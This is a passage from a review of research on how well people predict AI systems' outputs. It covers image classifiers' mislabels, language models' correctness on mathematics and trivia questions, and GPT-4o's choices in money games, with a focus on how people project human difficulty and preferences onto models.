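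Firestone also objected that the researchers had picked similar-looking options that they found tempting themselves, so it was unsurprising that other people chose them too. Dujmović and colleagues conceded this risk and said that the result doesn't show what would happen with all 1,000 labels. The result still shows how much the score depends on the alternatives.

The modest conclusion of Zhou and Firestone's 2019 paper still holds. Intuition predicts a machine's labels, right or wrong, better than most people had assumed, and mean agreement was above chance in all eight experiments. Their explanation of the agreement is less secure, and the critics seem to be right about Experiment 2. Participants in that experiment preferred AlexNet's first choice to its second, which Zhou and Firestone took as evidence that people "appreciate deeper features" of the images. But AlexNet was almost certain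 of its first choice, so its second may not have looked like a close competitor to people. Firestone also wrote in the review that both sides believe in educated guesses, which is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation of the experiment.

The two sides still disagree about the static images that nobody could match. Firestone accepted the result but attributed it to the limits of human eyesight, since a network receives exact pixel values and people don't. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* provides some evidence that faint changes affect people too. In one test, described by Google DeepMind (2024), people saw two copies of the same photograph, one altered to push networks toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and had to say which was more cat-like. They picked the "cat" copy more than half the time, even when no pixel had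 changed by more than two brightness levels. But people are less susceptible to such changes than networks are, and a slight preference in a forced choice falls far short of the ability to predict a label.

### Naming the picture instead of predicting the machine

In Experiment 3a, participants tried to predict the machine's label and matched it on 10.1% of images. In Experiment 3b, participants just named the picture and matched the machine's label on 10.0%, so being told to think like a machine apparently made no difference.

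The simplest explanation is that both groups looked for the label that best suited the picture. People can do this without any theory of how the machine works, or even knowing that a machine is involved. It is the task-solving shortcut applied to a picture with no right answer. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants had 48 labels to read and, as Firestone noted, often answered within a few seconds. If they had a weak theory of the machine, it might not have shown in their answers under those conditions.

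Zhou and Firestone pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one. AlexNet could not distinguish what a picture looked like from what it was, because it had to give every picture one of its labels. The participants had to do the same, so some of their agreement with AlexNet may come from the rules of the task.

Participants also knew that every picture had caused a surprising answer, so they never had to work out whether the machine would make a mistake. Firestone nevertheless told a reporter that "people have a good intuition for when a machine will misbehave", according to VentureBeat's *humans can predict how machines misclassify adversarial images* (2019). The 2019 experiments tested whether people could guess the machine's answer once they knew it was wrong. But anyone who relies on a classifier in practice has to predict when it will be wrong, usually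 with ordinary photographs.

### Ordinary photographs

Classifiers mislabel some ordinary, unaltered photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* collected thousands by keeping pictures that existing classifiers got wrong, and one network of the time labeled only about 2% of them correctly.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested whether explanations help people predict the labels that ResNet-50 gives to photographs. Their control group of 40 people saw no explanations. Each participant judged 89 photographs: 30 that ResNet-50 labeled correctly, 29 standard ImageNet photographs that it mislabeled, and 30 natural adversarial photographs that it also mislabeled. For each photograph, participants chose between ResNet-50's label and one alternative, which was the true label when ResNet-50 was wrong.

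According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical person in the control group predicted ResNet-50's label correctly about 97% of the time when that label was right. When the label was wrong, the figure was only about 26% for the natural adversarial photographs and 27% for the standard ones. Both are far below the chance level of 50%, because people kept choosing the true label. For example, they recognized an accordion in one picture and expected ResNet-50 to label it "accordion", but its label was "vacuum".

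Folke and colleagues conclude that people assume by default that a classifier will label an image as they would. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) named this habit "cognitive anthropomorphism", the expectation that AI has the same nature as human intelligence. It is closely related to *projection*, the assumption that an AI has the same difficulties or preferences as people.

These percentages also show how strongly the selection of pictures affects a baseline. If the classifier is right on a fraction $m$ of the test pictures, a typical participant's overall accuracy is roughly

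$$0.97m + 0.27(1-m)$$

For the 89 pictures in the experiment, this comes to about 51%, which looks like pure guessing. If the same people saw pictures that the classifier labels correctly 80% of the time, it would be 83%. Readers can learn little about people's understanding from a single overall score unless the experimenters also report how often the classifier was right. For a set of experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), researchers made sure the classifier was right exactly half the time, as Hase and Bansal had done with movie reviews.

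However, people had some ability to predict ResNet-50's mistakes. They chose its wrong label about a quarter of the time when it made a mistake, but chose the wrong alternative only about 3% of the time when it was right. Either they found the misleading pictures harder to recognize themselves, or they noticed something in them that could mislead a machine.

A follow-up by Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), suggests that people can use such clues when the task directs them to. It reports five experiments with unaltered photographs, such as a bird whose shadow makes it resemble a sundial and a straw beach umbrella that resembles a broom. Participants could predict which photographs machines would get wrong and what the wrong label would be. The first four experiments used two-option questions, but the result held in the fifth, which showed photographs one at a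 time in a continuous stream. The researchers suggest that people can sense how hard a photograph is to classify.

This is consistent with the results of Folke and colleagues. People can pick out the odd photographs when they are looking for mistakes, but when they choose between a true label and a false one, they have a strong reason to choose the true one. They may know more about a classifier's weaknesses than they use when they predict its answers.

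### Learning from experience

People who assume that a classifier labels images as they would might learn otherwise by watching it make mistakes. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a classifier that labeled photographs as about baseball or not. Many of the photographs that weren't about baseball showed other sports. The 149 participants, most of whom had no experience with image classifiers, predicted the label for 60 photographs in three blocks of 20 and were shown the classifier's label after each prediction. About the top third in the final block earned a bonus.

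The classifier was right on exactly 14 photographs in each block. Participants who saw only the photographs averaged 12.0 correct predictions in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. They could have scored 14 every time by assuming that the classifier was always right, because they recognized about 98% of the baseball photographs correctly themselves. (A second group also saw the photographs that were most similar according to the network, and reached 14.3 in the last block.)

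These scores might suggest that people learned nothing useful about the classifier, but the arithmetic is less harsh. Suppose someone predicts a mistake on $n$ of the 20 photographs and is right about a fraction $q$ of those. Each correct suspicion adds a point to the 14, and each false alarm costs one:

$$\text{score} = 14 + n(2q-1)$$

Predicting mistakes therefore raises a person's score only if more than half of those predictions are correct. A person who picks six photographs at random will, on average, be right about 30% of them and score 11.6. A person who is right about 40% of their six picks has some insight into the classifier but scores only 12.8, less than the 14 they would get by predicting no mistakes.

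The participants' comments, written before they learned the classifier's answer, show a sign of such insight. They commented most often on photographs that the classifier mistook for baseball, so they seem to have noticed something about these pictures. Some of the better predictors reported changing their minds about what mattered, from bats and gloves to the field and the uniforms, while one of the weaker ones wrote that only "my confusion" had changed.

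Sixty photographs is not much practice, and more might work better. But an earlier experiment by Bos and others, which Glasgow and colleagues cite, also found that people did not learn to predict a classifier over several trials. Zhou and Firestone did see accuracy rise during their static experiment, which they took as a sign that familiarity helps. However, all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so participants may have ruled out images they had already matched with other labels.

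### Current vision-language models

AlexNet and ResNet-50 are now of historical interest. People now mostly encounter machine vision through vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. These models make far fewer obvious mistakes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models with people at describing photographs. For scenes of complex social behavior, the older models' descriptions were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while recent models do about as well as people. The task-solving shortcut should therefore work better than it did in 2019, because the models are right more often.

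Their remaining mistakes could be harder to guess. Liu et al. (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that classifiers make consistently different mistakes from people, even when the classifiers are more accurate. A person who expects a model to struggle with blurry or cluttered pictures may therefore mispredict which pictures it gets wrong. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that vision-language models fail at tasks that look trivial, such as judging whether two circles overlap. It also describes models giving the same answer when the picture is completely blurred, because the wording of the question predicts the answer better than the pixels do.

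The mistakes do follow patterns that a predictor could learn. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted the mistakes of leading models by cause. When two models both got a question wrong, the cause was the same 71% to 76% of the time. A smaller model could learn to predict, from the picture and question alone, when and how a larger one would fail. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* describes a similar "mentor" network that predicts another image classifier's errors. Both predictors learned from past mistakes, so they show that the input contains useful clues, but not that a person without that training would notice them.

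Asking the model itself is not a reliable alternative. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld either the picture or the text from ten vision-language models, asked whether restoring it would change their answer, and then restored it. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. The median rate of change was 70.1% on one task, while the median predicted rate was no higher than 9.6% on any task. Hong and Roth's volunteers made a similar mistake when they expected a language model to give the same answer to a changed question.

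None of these recent studies measured how well people predict a vision-language model's answers. An experiment that did would need two groups without explanations, one that sees the picture and the question and one that sees only the question. If the model answers mostly from the question's wording, the group that never sees the picture could predict its answers better.

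## Predicting which questions a language model will answer correctly

Someone who is deciding whether to give a question to a language model wants to know if the answer will be right. The task-solving shortcut doesn't settle this. A person who solves the problem knows what a correct answer looks like, but still has to guess whether the model will find it. The obvious guess is that a model struggles with whatever people struggle with, which is projection of difficulty. (People also project preferences onto models, but that is a separate matter.)

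A crude method is to predict that the model will answer every question correctly. To do better, people have to know which questions it is more likely to get wrong.

The most detailed experiments used ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and even older models, so their accuracy figures are now out of date. Their findings about people are probably less dated, though people's expectations of AI must have changed too.

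### School mathematics and ChatGPT 3.5

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong, with about 41 adults per problem on average. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5.

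ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and the average person answered 67% correctly. How hard a problem was for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it wrong. ChatGPT failed roughly one in five problems at every level of human difficulty, so it did much better than people on the hardest problems and worse on the easiest.

In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 others predicted a randomly chosen person's. Everyone answered ten problems and gave the percent chance that ChatGPT (or the other person) had answered each one correctly. Neither group knew about the other, so the instructions did not prompt anyone to compare people with machines.

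For each percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their predicted chance of success by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate changed by about zero. Participants gave it roughly a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their average prediction, 80%, was very close to its actual success rate.

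The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep, which could mean that participants partly understood that different things are hard for ChatGPT than for people. They may also simply have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for this second explanation. Among the participants who predicted a person's performance, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of -0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

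How much this mistake costs depends on what the prediction is for. Suppose a person must say "right" or "wrong" for each problem, and their beliefs match the averages above. Even the hardest problems get a 65% chance, so the person says "right" every time and is correct on 82% of problems, exactly as if they had ignored difficulty. The usual penalty for percentage forecasts is the squared gap between the forecast $b$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true chance of success is $s$, the expected penalty is

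$$s(1-s) + (b-s)^2$$

When $s$ is 0.82, the first term is 0.148, and nobody can avoid it without knowing more about the particular problem. A forecast of 90% adds only 0.006, and a forecast of 65% adds 0.029. Projection does more harm when someone has to choose between the model and an alternative, because a modest error can change the choice.

### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

A teacher worries more when a student fails a very easy problem than when the student fails a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux formalize this reasoning in their Ability Model. Each person or AI has a single level of ability $\theta$, each problem has a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance of success $p(\theta,\delta)$ rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They also assume that success on a harder problem is stronger evidence of high ability, and that failure on an easier problem is stronger evidence of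 low ability.

For example, suppose that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, and a weak one solves 90% and 30%. One observed answer then changes a predictor's expectations as follows:

| Observed answer | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Easy problem, right | 52% | 51% |
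| Hard problem, right | 70% | 58% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 30% | 42% |
| Easy problem, wrong | 9% | 34% |

The easy mistake has the largest effect because a weak AI is ten times as likely as a strong one to make it (10% versus 1%), but only a little more than twice as likely to fail on the hard problem.

This is sensible reasoning as long as "easy" means easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people see the difficulty of a problem for an AI as a mixture of its difficulty for humans, $\delta^H$, and its actual difficulty for the AI, $\delta^A$:

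$$\tilde{\delta}^A = \lambda\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\delta^A$$

The weight $\lambda$ measures how much people project human difficulty onto the AI. At $\lambda=1$, people assume that whatever is easy for humans is easy for the AI. But ChatGPT 3.5 failed about one in five of even the easiest problems, so a mistake on an easy problem didn't indicate that it would do badly on others.

To test the model, the researchers asked participants for the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, showed them its answer to a different problem, and asked again. Participants' expectations moved in the predicted directions, but not by the predicted amounts. After a success, expectations rose about 13 points more if the observed problem came from the hard set than if it came from the easy set. After a failure, they fell only about 5 points more if the problem came from the easy set. (These figures multiply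 the estimated slopes by the gap in difficulty between the sets.) This may be partly because participants always had to predict a hard problem, so they may have seen an answer to another hard problem as more relevant, regardless of what it implied about ChatGPT's general ability.

A mistake can also look stupid because it is far from any sensible answer. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that responds to each question by picking from a library of human-vetted answers. It sometimes picks the answer to a different question. One user who asked which car seat to buy got advice on where to install one, and another got a discussion of baby food brands. Parents rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make the first kind of mistake.

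In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful exchanges with the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Their estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more when the useless answers were strange than when they were more understandable mistakes. Afterward, 39% of the parents who saw the strange answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Fewer of them went on to use Dewey, but the numbers were small, roughly 6 people compared with 15.

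Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias, because most users know very little about how a given AI works or what it was trained on. Predicting that it will perform like a person may be the best they can do at first.

### Handing over whole categories of work

Projection should matter most when an AI is better than people at one kind of task and worse at another. Dreyfuss and Raux created such a case with the same mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. For each of 60 practice problems, participants chose a human or the AI to solve it and learned whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each color.

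The best decision is to give the green problems to the AI and the blue ones to people, which yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. But someone who believes in a single ability will see the AI do far better than people on the green problems and conclude that it must also be better at the blue ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who projects fully, using the AI for only one kind of task is never a stable choice. Not using it at all is always stable, because someone who doesn't try the AI sees no evidence in its favor.

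The researchers tried to weaken projection by changing how they presented the AI. One group of 59 people saw it as "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and whose answers appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The other 58 saw it as a "black box", described without reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34% gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best decision was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group.

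These percentages correspond to about 20 people in one group and 9 in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is more certain, because an earlier sample of 309 people also showed a drop in over-adoption. That sample did not show more people making the best decision, apparently because many participants misjudged which color marked the harder problems. For the second sample, the researchers labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

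The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which could reduce over-adoption by itself. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for initial expectations. Over-adoption also did fairly little harm in this experiment. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2 correct answers out of 20, 1.2 fewer than the best decision, while giving everything to people yields 10.1.

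### Generalizing from one answer to another question

Users often have to guess how a model that did well in one subject, such as school mathematics, will do in another. Vafa and colleagues drew 16,347 questions from two collections of tests for language models, on subjects ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants in their survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name a particular model.

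In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's estimates, which is reasonable because a correct answer about a television sitcom is hardly evidence about arithmetic. To avoid collecting mostly unchanged estimates, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model to recognize the pairs that made people change their minds, and they included more such pairs in the next stage. The final 18,972 judgments are therefore good evidence of how people generalize, but they overstate how often people do so.

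The trained program predicted that people would change their estimates after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, and the survey data also showed more changes after wrong answers. It predicted that a model's correct answer to a basic question about color would hardly affect people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer often would. The Ability Model implies the same for very easy questions.

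Such generalizations can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else, so it makes no mistakes. The same user sees the second model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus and assumes that it can do all of mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of questions of the three kinds, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

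To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with people's expectations. They scored each expectation by

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $b$ is the stated chance of success, $y$ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A large $\alpha$ describes a cautious user. At $\alpha=99$, for instance, the user relies on the model only when at least 99% sure that it will be right. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at $\alpha=1$ (0.569) and the lowest at $\alpha=99$ (0.379).

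The paper's claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious rests on that reversal, which is weak evidence. At $\alpha=99$, the highest score was 0.392, for a much smaller model, Alpaca. Almost the whole score at that setting comes from questions that the model got wrong, so the figures mean that people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of success on such questions. The expectations also came from the trained program, which had learned from judgments about an unnamed model. People who knew the model was GPT-4 might have expected something else. These scores don't show that the problem was large, though the calculus example shows that it is possible.

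Individual cases are more convincing. In one, Llama-2 70B, an open model of the time, correctly tracked which soccer player ended up in which position after a series of trades. Seeing that answer made people more confident that the model would get an almost identical question right, but it got that question wrong.

### Expecting one general ability

People may fall into the calculus trap more easily with an AI than with another person. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many a partner had, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate in each topic as the human partners, so any difference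 in the estimates had to come from what people believed about AI.

A third of the workers never learned how their partner had done, so feedback did not influence their estimates. They expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, compared with 0.8 more for another person. They also relied less on their own experience when they judged an AI. Workers who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to do worse on it too, but expected an AI to score about the same as usual. This agrees with the gentler slope that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT.

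The other workers saw their partner's actual score after every set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after all 16 sets, their score estimates for the more accurate AI partners were about 0.6 questions higher than for equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues also estimated how strongly workers thought that skill in one topic implied skill in another. The correlations they assumed were much higher for AI partners than for human ones, although the actual correlations were similar. When workers saw the first scores of a weak AI partner, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two in which they had already underestimated it. They noticed some of its strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average.

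This study covers only trivia and AI systems from before 2023, but its result helps explain why people in the delegation experiment gave an AI either all of the work or none of it.

### Human difficulty as a guide to mistakes

Projection is a mistake only if human difficulty poorly predicts a model's errors. Human difficulty was useless for predicting ChatGPT 3.5's errors on school mathematics, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that it worked quite well across a wider range of questions. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data.

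In the first of the researchers' two human studies, participants saw only the questions and did not predict any model's performance. The researchers used the participants' judgments to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. Every model's accuracy fell as difficulty increased, and the correlations were high in almost every case.

The two results are compatible because they cover different ranges of difficulty. The additions went up to 100 digits and the anagrams up to 20 letters, and questions that long are hard for nearly any person or program without tools. The school problems stopped at high school level. People who expect a model to find hard what they find hard will do well at telling trivial questions from nearly impossible ones, but may do no better than chance within the narrower range where most of their own questions fall.

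Zhou and colleagues also looked for a level of difficulty below which a model makes no mistakes, and found almost none. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the same sum was written with a plus sign. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, though it was nearly perfect on the easier science questions. Users could therefore trust the general trend that models do better on easier questions, but could not assume that a model would answer a particular easy question correctly.

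Newer models also declined to answer less often. The earliest models frequently produced something that wasn't an answer, so users could at least tell that the model had failed. Newer models usually gave a plausible answer, whether or not it was right, and didn't become much more likely to decline as questions got harder.

#### When the answer is already visible

In the second human study by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw a question and a model's output, and marked the output as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct. Such errors were rare only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Participants were judging an answer, as an overseer must, rather than predicting success from the question alone.

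In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and others also showed people models' answers with their ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared people's confidence with the models' own using expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Answers given with 90% confidence, for example, should be right 90% of the time. The error was much lower for the models than for the people, who were mostly too confident on the multiple-choice questions.

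So the models' own confidence contained information about their mistakes that readers didn't get. These participants had more information than those in Dreyfuss and Raux's study, who saw only the problem. But an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and the study doesn't show whether people would have been better calibrated without one.

### Current models

The leading models of 2026 rarely fail on simple questions, so researchers have to search for their mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 544 elementary questions, many about pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a scene have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in families of four close variants and included only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Four people tried the original question in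 each family, and it stayed in the test if at least three of them solved it.

Even on these questions, the top five of 18 models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of attempts. Someone who predicted a correct answer from GPT-6.2 Astra every time would be right 97.8% of the time.

The models' remaining mistakes tended to be on the kinds of questions people found easier. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The models had the opposite order, with 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was -0.64, where -1 would be a complete reversal. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories.

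In the final test, questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that three solved (89% against 93% accuracy). This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because one person's failure is little evidence of a question's difficulty. Even if 90% of people can solve a question, all four testers will solve it only about two-thirds of the time. The selection of questions matters more. The researchers removed questions that many people failed and questions that models always passed, and a relationship that holds across a wide range of difficulty can disappear among the questions that remain.

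*The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles, grouped by how many of three human judgments were correct. The models' accuracy generally rose with the number of correct human judgments. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles with no correct human judgments and 47% of those with three. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct human judgments, so a person who expected it to fail on those would usually have been wrong.

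*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a similar mixture for French trivia. Average model accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. But on the six topics where the models scored lowest, their accuracy was close to random guessing at every level, while the accuracy of five French speakers declined gradually as the questions got harder. This is probably because the models were trained on little text about these topics. For such topics, the amount that has been written would be a better guide to a model's accuracy than the difficulty of the question.

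Some easy questions have no such explanation. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern". GPT-4o, by then an older model, often answered "torch".

#### Learning from a model's failures

The Ability Model treats a failure on an easy question as evidence that a language model is more likely to fail on every other question. In the elementary test of 2026, such failures barely predicted failures on nearly identical questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of getting every attempt right across a family of four variants, compared with 77.4% if its failures on different variants had been unrelated. For the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants.

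Different models often failed on the same variant of a question, though. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of their 89 failed attempts. Another model's mistake on a question may therefore be a better clue that a model will fail it than the model's own mistake on a similar question, and both may be better clues than whether people find the question hard. The researchers didn't ask anyone to make such predictions, so it is unclear how well people could use these clues.

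None of these studies shows whether experienced users predict better. Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants how familiar they were with AI, but used the answers only as a statistical control. Practice within an experiment helped somewhat. The trivia players improved over the first few sets, and nearly three-quarters of the black-box group in the delegation experiment made the best decision after 60 problems. Neither experiment involved people who had worked with one model for months.

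Such people could learn a few useful rules, such as that models are worse at counting objects in a picture than at logic. In the elementary test, about 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, and another 8% from answering the familiar version of a question whose details had changed. But these rules may hardly improve the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. As with the baseball photographs, predicting a mistake improves accuracy only if the prediction is right more than half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra fails on about 2% of attempts, so if a user picks out questions that are ten times riskier than average and predicts failure on each, about four in five of those predictions will still be wrong. An experiment could still detect what this user knows by asking for the percentage chance of a mistake on each question.

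## Predicting the choices and preferences of a language model

Some requests to a language model have no right answer, such as how much of a user's money to put at risk, or whether the user should take a smaller payment sooner instead of a larger one later. People can't predict the model's answers to these by solving the task themselves. That shortcut works for a mathematics problem because a capable person and a capable model tend to reach the same correct answer. They have no such reason to share preferences, and even people disagree with each other about how much risk is worth taking.

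People can still guess that the model will choose what they would choose themselves, or what most people would choose. In both cases, they project human preferences onto the model, rather than what humans find difficult.

### Ten problems about money

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people predict a chatbot's choices. The study took place in January 2025 with 300 people in the United States, who earned about $4 each. Participants first made their own choices in nine problems about risk, delay, giving and strategy, with small amounts of real money at stake. They then read the instructions given to a chatbot that made the same choices on behalf of a busy user, and predicted its average answer. A tenth problem appeared only in the prediction part. Each prediction within 10% of the true average earned 10 cents.

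The chatbot was GPT-4o, but the researchers didn't name it or show any of its answers. The predictions were therefore untutored, apart from whatever participants had learned by using chatbots. These are the averages for seven of the problems, in tokens unless marked otherwise:

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100, with a 35% chance of tripling it | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 |
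| Wager from 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times as much | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.33% | 51.17% | 10.08% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 |

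In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4o was more generous than people when it gave money away but far less cooperative in this game, so anyone who thought of it as generally kind or generally selfish would have predicted one of the two wrongly. It also reacted to the odds much more strongly than participants expected, wagering 12% of the tokens in the first problem and 62% in the second, compared with their predictions of 36% and 48%. In the three remaining problems, all about giving, GPT-4o again gave more than participants predicted.

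### Scoring the predictions

He and colleagues wanted to know whether the average prediction was closer to the model's choice or to people's own. For each problem, let $\bar{X}$ be the average human choice, $\bar{P}$ the average prediction and $\bar{Y}$ the model's average choice. Their measure, relative prediction accuracy, is

$$\text{RPA} = 1 - \frac{|\bar{P}-\bar{Y}|}{|\bar{P}-\bar{Y}| + |\bar{P}-\bar{X}|}$$

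The score is 1 if the prediction matches the model, 0 if it matches people, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. For the gift from 100 tokens, the prediction was 17.26 tokens from GPT-4o's choice (48.94 − 31.68) and 4.41 from people's (31.68 − 27.27):

$$\text{RPA} = 1 - \frac{17.26}{17.26 + 4.41} \approx 0.20$$

People expected GPT-4o to be more generous than they were themselves, but they predicted only a fifth of the actual difference. This was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08, for the guessing game. The tenth problem has no score because nobody made that choice themselves.

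The wager from 100 tokens scored 0.15, which looks like a similar result but isn't. Participants wagered 31.99 tokens and expected GPT-4o to wager *more*, 36.48, when it actually wagered only 11.77. They would have done better to assume that it wagered as much as they did. The formula hides this because it uses distances without directions. A version that keeps the direction is

$$\frac{\bar{P}-\bar{X}}{\bar{Y}-\bar{X}}$$

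This still gives 0.20 for the gift, but −0.22 for the wager. In the other eight scored problems, the average prediction moved toward the model, so the two versions agree. But RPA cannot be negative, so a score slightly above zero is no evidence that people knew anything about the model, even if the confidence interval excludes zero.

The score also doesn't measure how accurate individuals were, and their predictions varied about as much as their choices did. He and colleagues rescaled every problem to run from 0 to 100 and calculated each participant's average error. Their estimates imply a typical error of about 32 points. Picking numbers at random would have given an error of about 31 points, and always choosing the middle of the scale about 20. The middle did well partly because GPT-4o tended to split money evenly, but the average participant did no better than random numbers and so had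 very little useful intuition about this model.

### People in general and oneself

Two people who both expect a chatbot to act like a human may still make different predictions, because each has a different human in mind. He and colleagues therefore separate *anthropomorphic projection*, which pulls predictions toward the average person's choice, from *self-projection*, which pulls each person's prediction toward their own. Their model of a prediction by person $i$, who would choose $X_i$, can be written as

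$$P_i = \bar{X} + r(\bar{Y}-\bar{X}) + \rho(X_i-\bar{X})$$

Here $r$ is the share of the difference between people and the model that predictors allow for. RPA estimates $r$ as long as the average prediction lies between the two. The weight $\rho$ measures self-projection. The last term averages to zero across all predictions because generous and stingy people cancel out, so the averages in the table can't show self-projection.

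To estimate $\rho$, the researchers compared participants with each other. For the gift from 100 tokens, each extra token a participant gave went with a prediction 0.35 tokens higher. Someone who gave nothing typically predicted that the model would give about 22 tokens, and someone who gave half predicted about 40. The slope was between 0.33 and 0.50 in eight of the nine problems. It was 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma, where people who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than people who defected did.

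The tenth problem, a gift from 200 tokens, tested whether participants were just repeating remembered answers, because they had never made that choice themselves. Their gifts in the similar problems still predicted the choice they expected from GPT-4o, while their wagers predicted it poorly. They seem to have projected their generosity onto GPT-4o, not just repeated an earlier answer.

$r$ and $\rho$ added up to between 0.28 and 0.60. They would add up to 1 if everyone's predictions mixed only their own preference with some knowledge of the model, so the predictions also gave a large weight to what people in general choose.

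Someone who doesn't know what other people choose can reasonably treat their own choice as a sample of one, and if chatbots resemble people, that choice is some evidence about chatbots too. But all 300 participants were predicting the same number, so whatever it was, the part of their disagreement that came from their own tastes had to be error.

#### When a better model makes its user worse off

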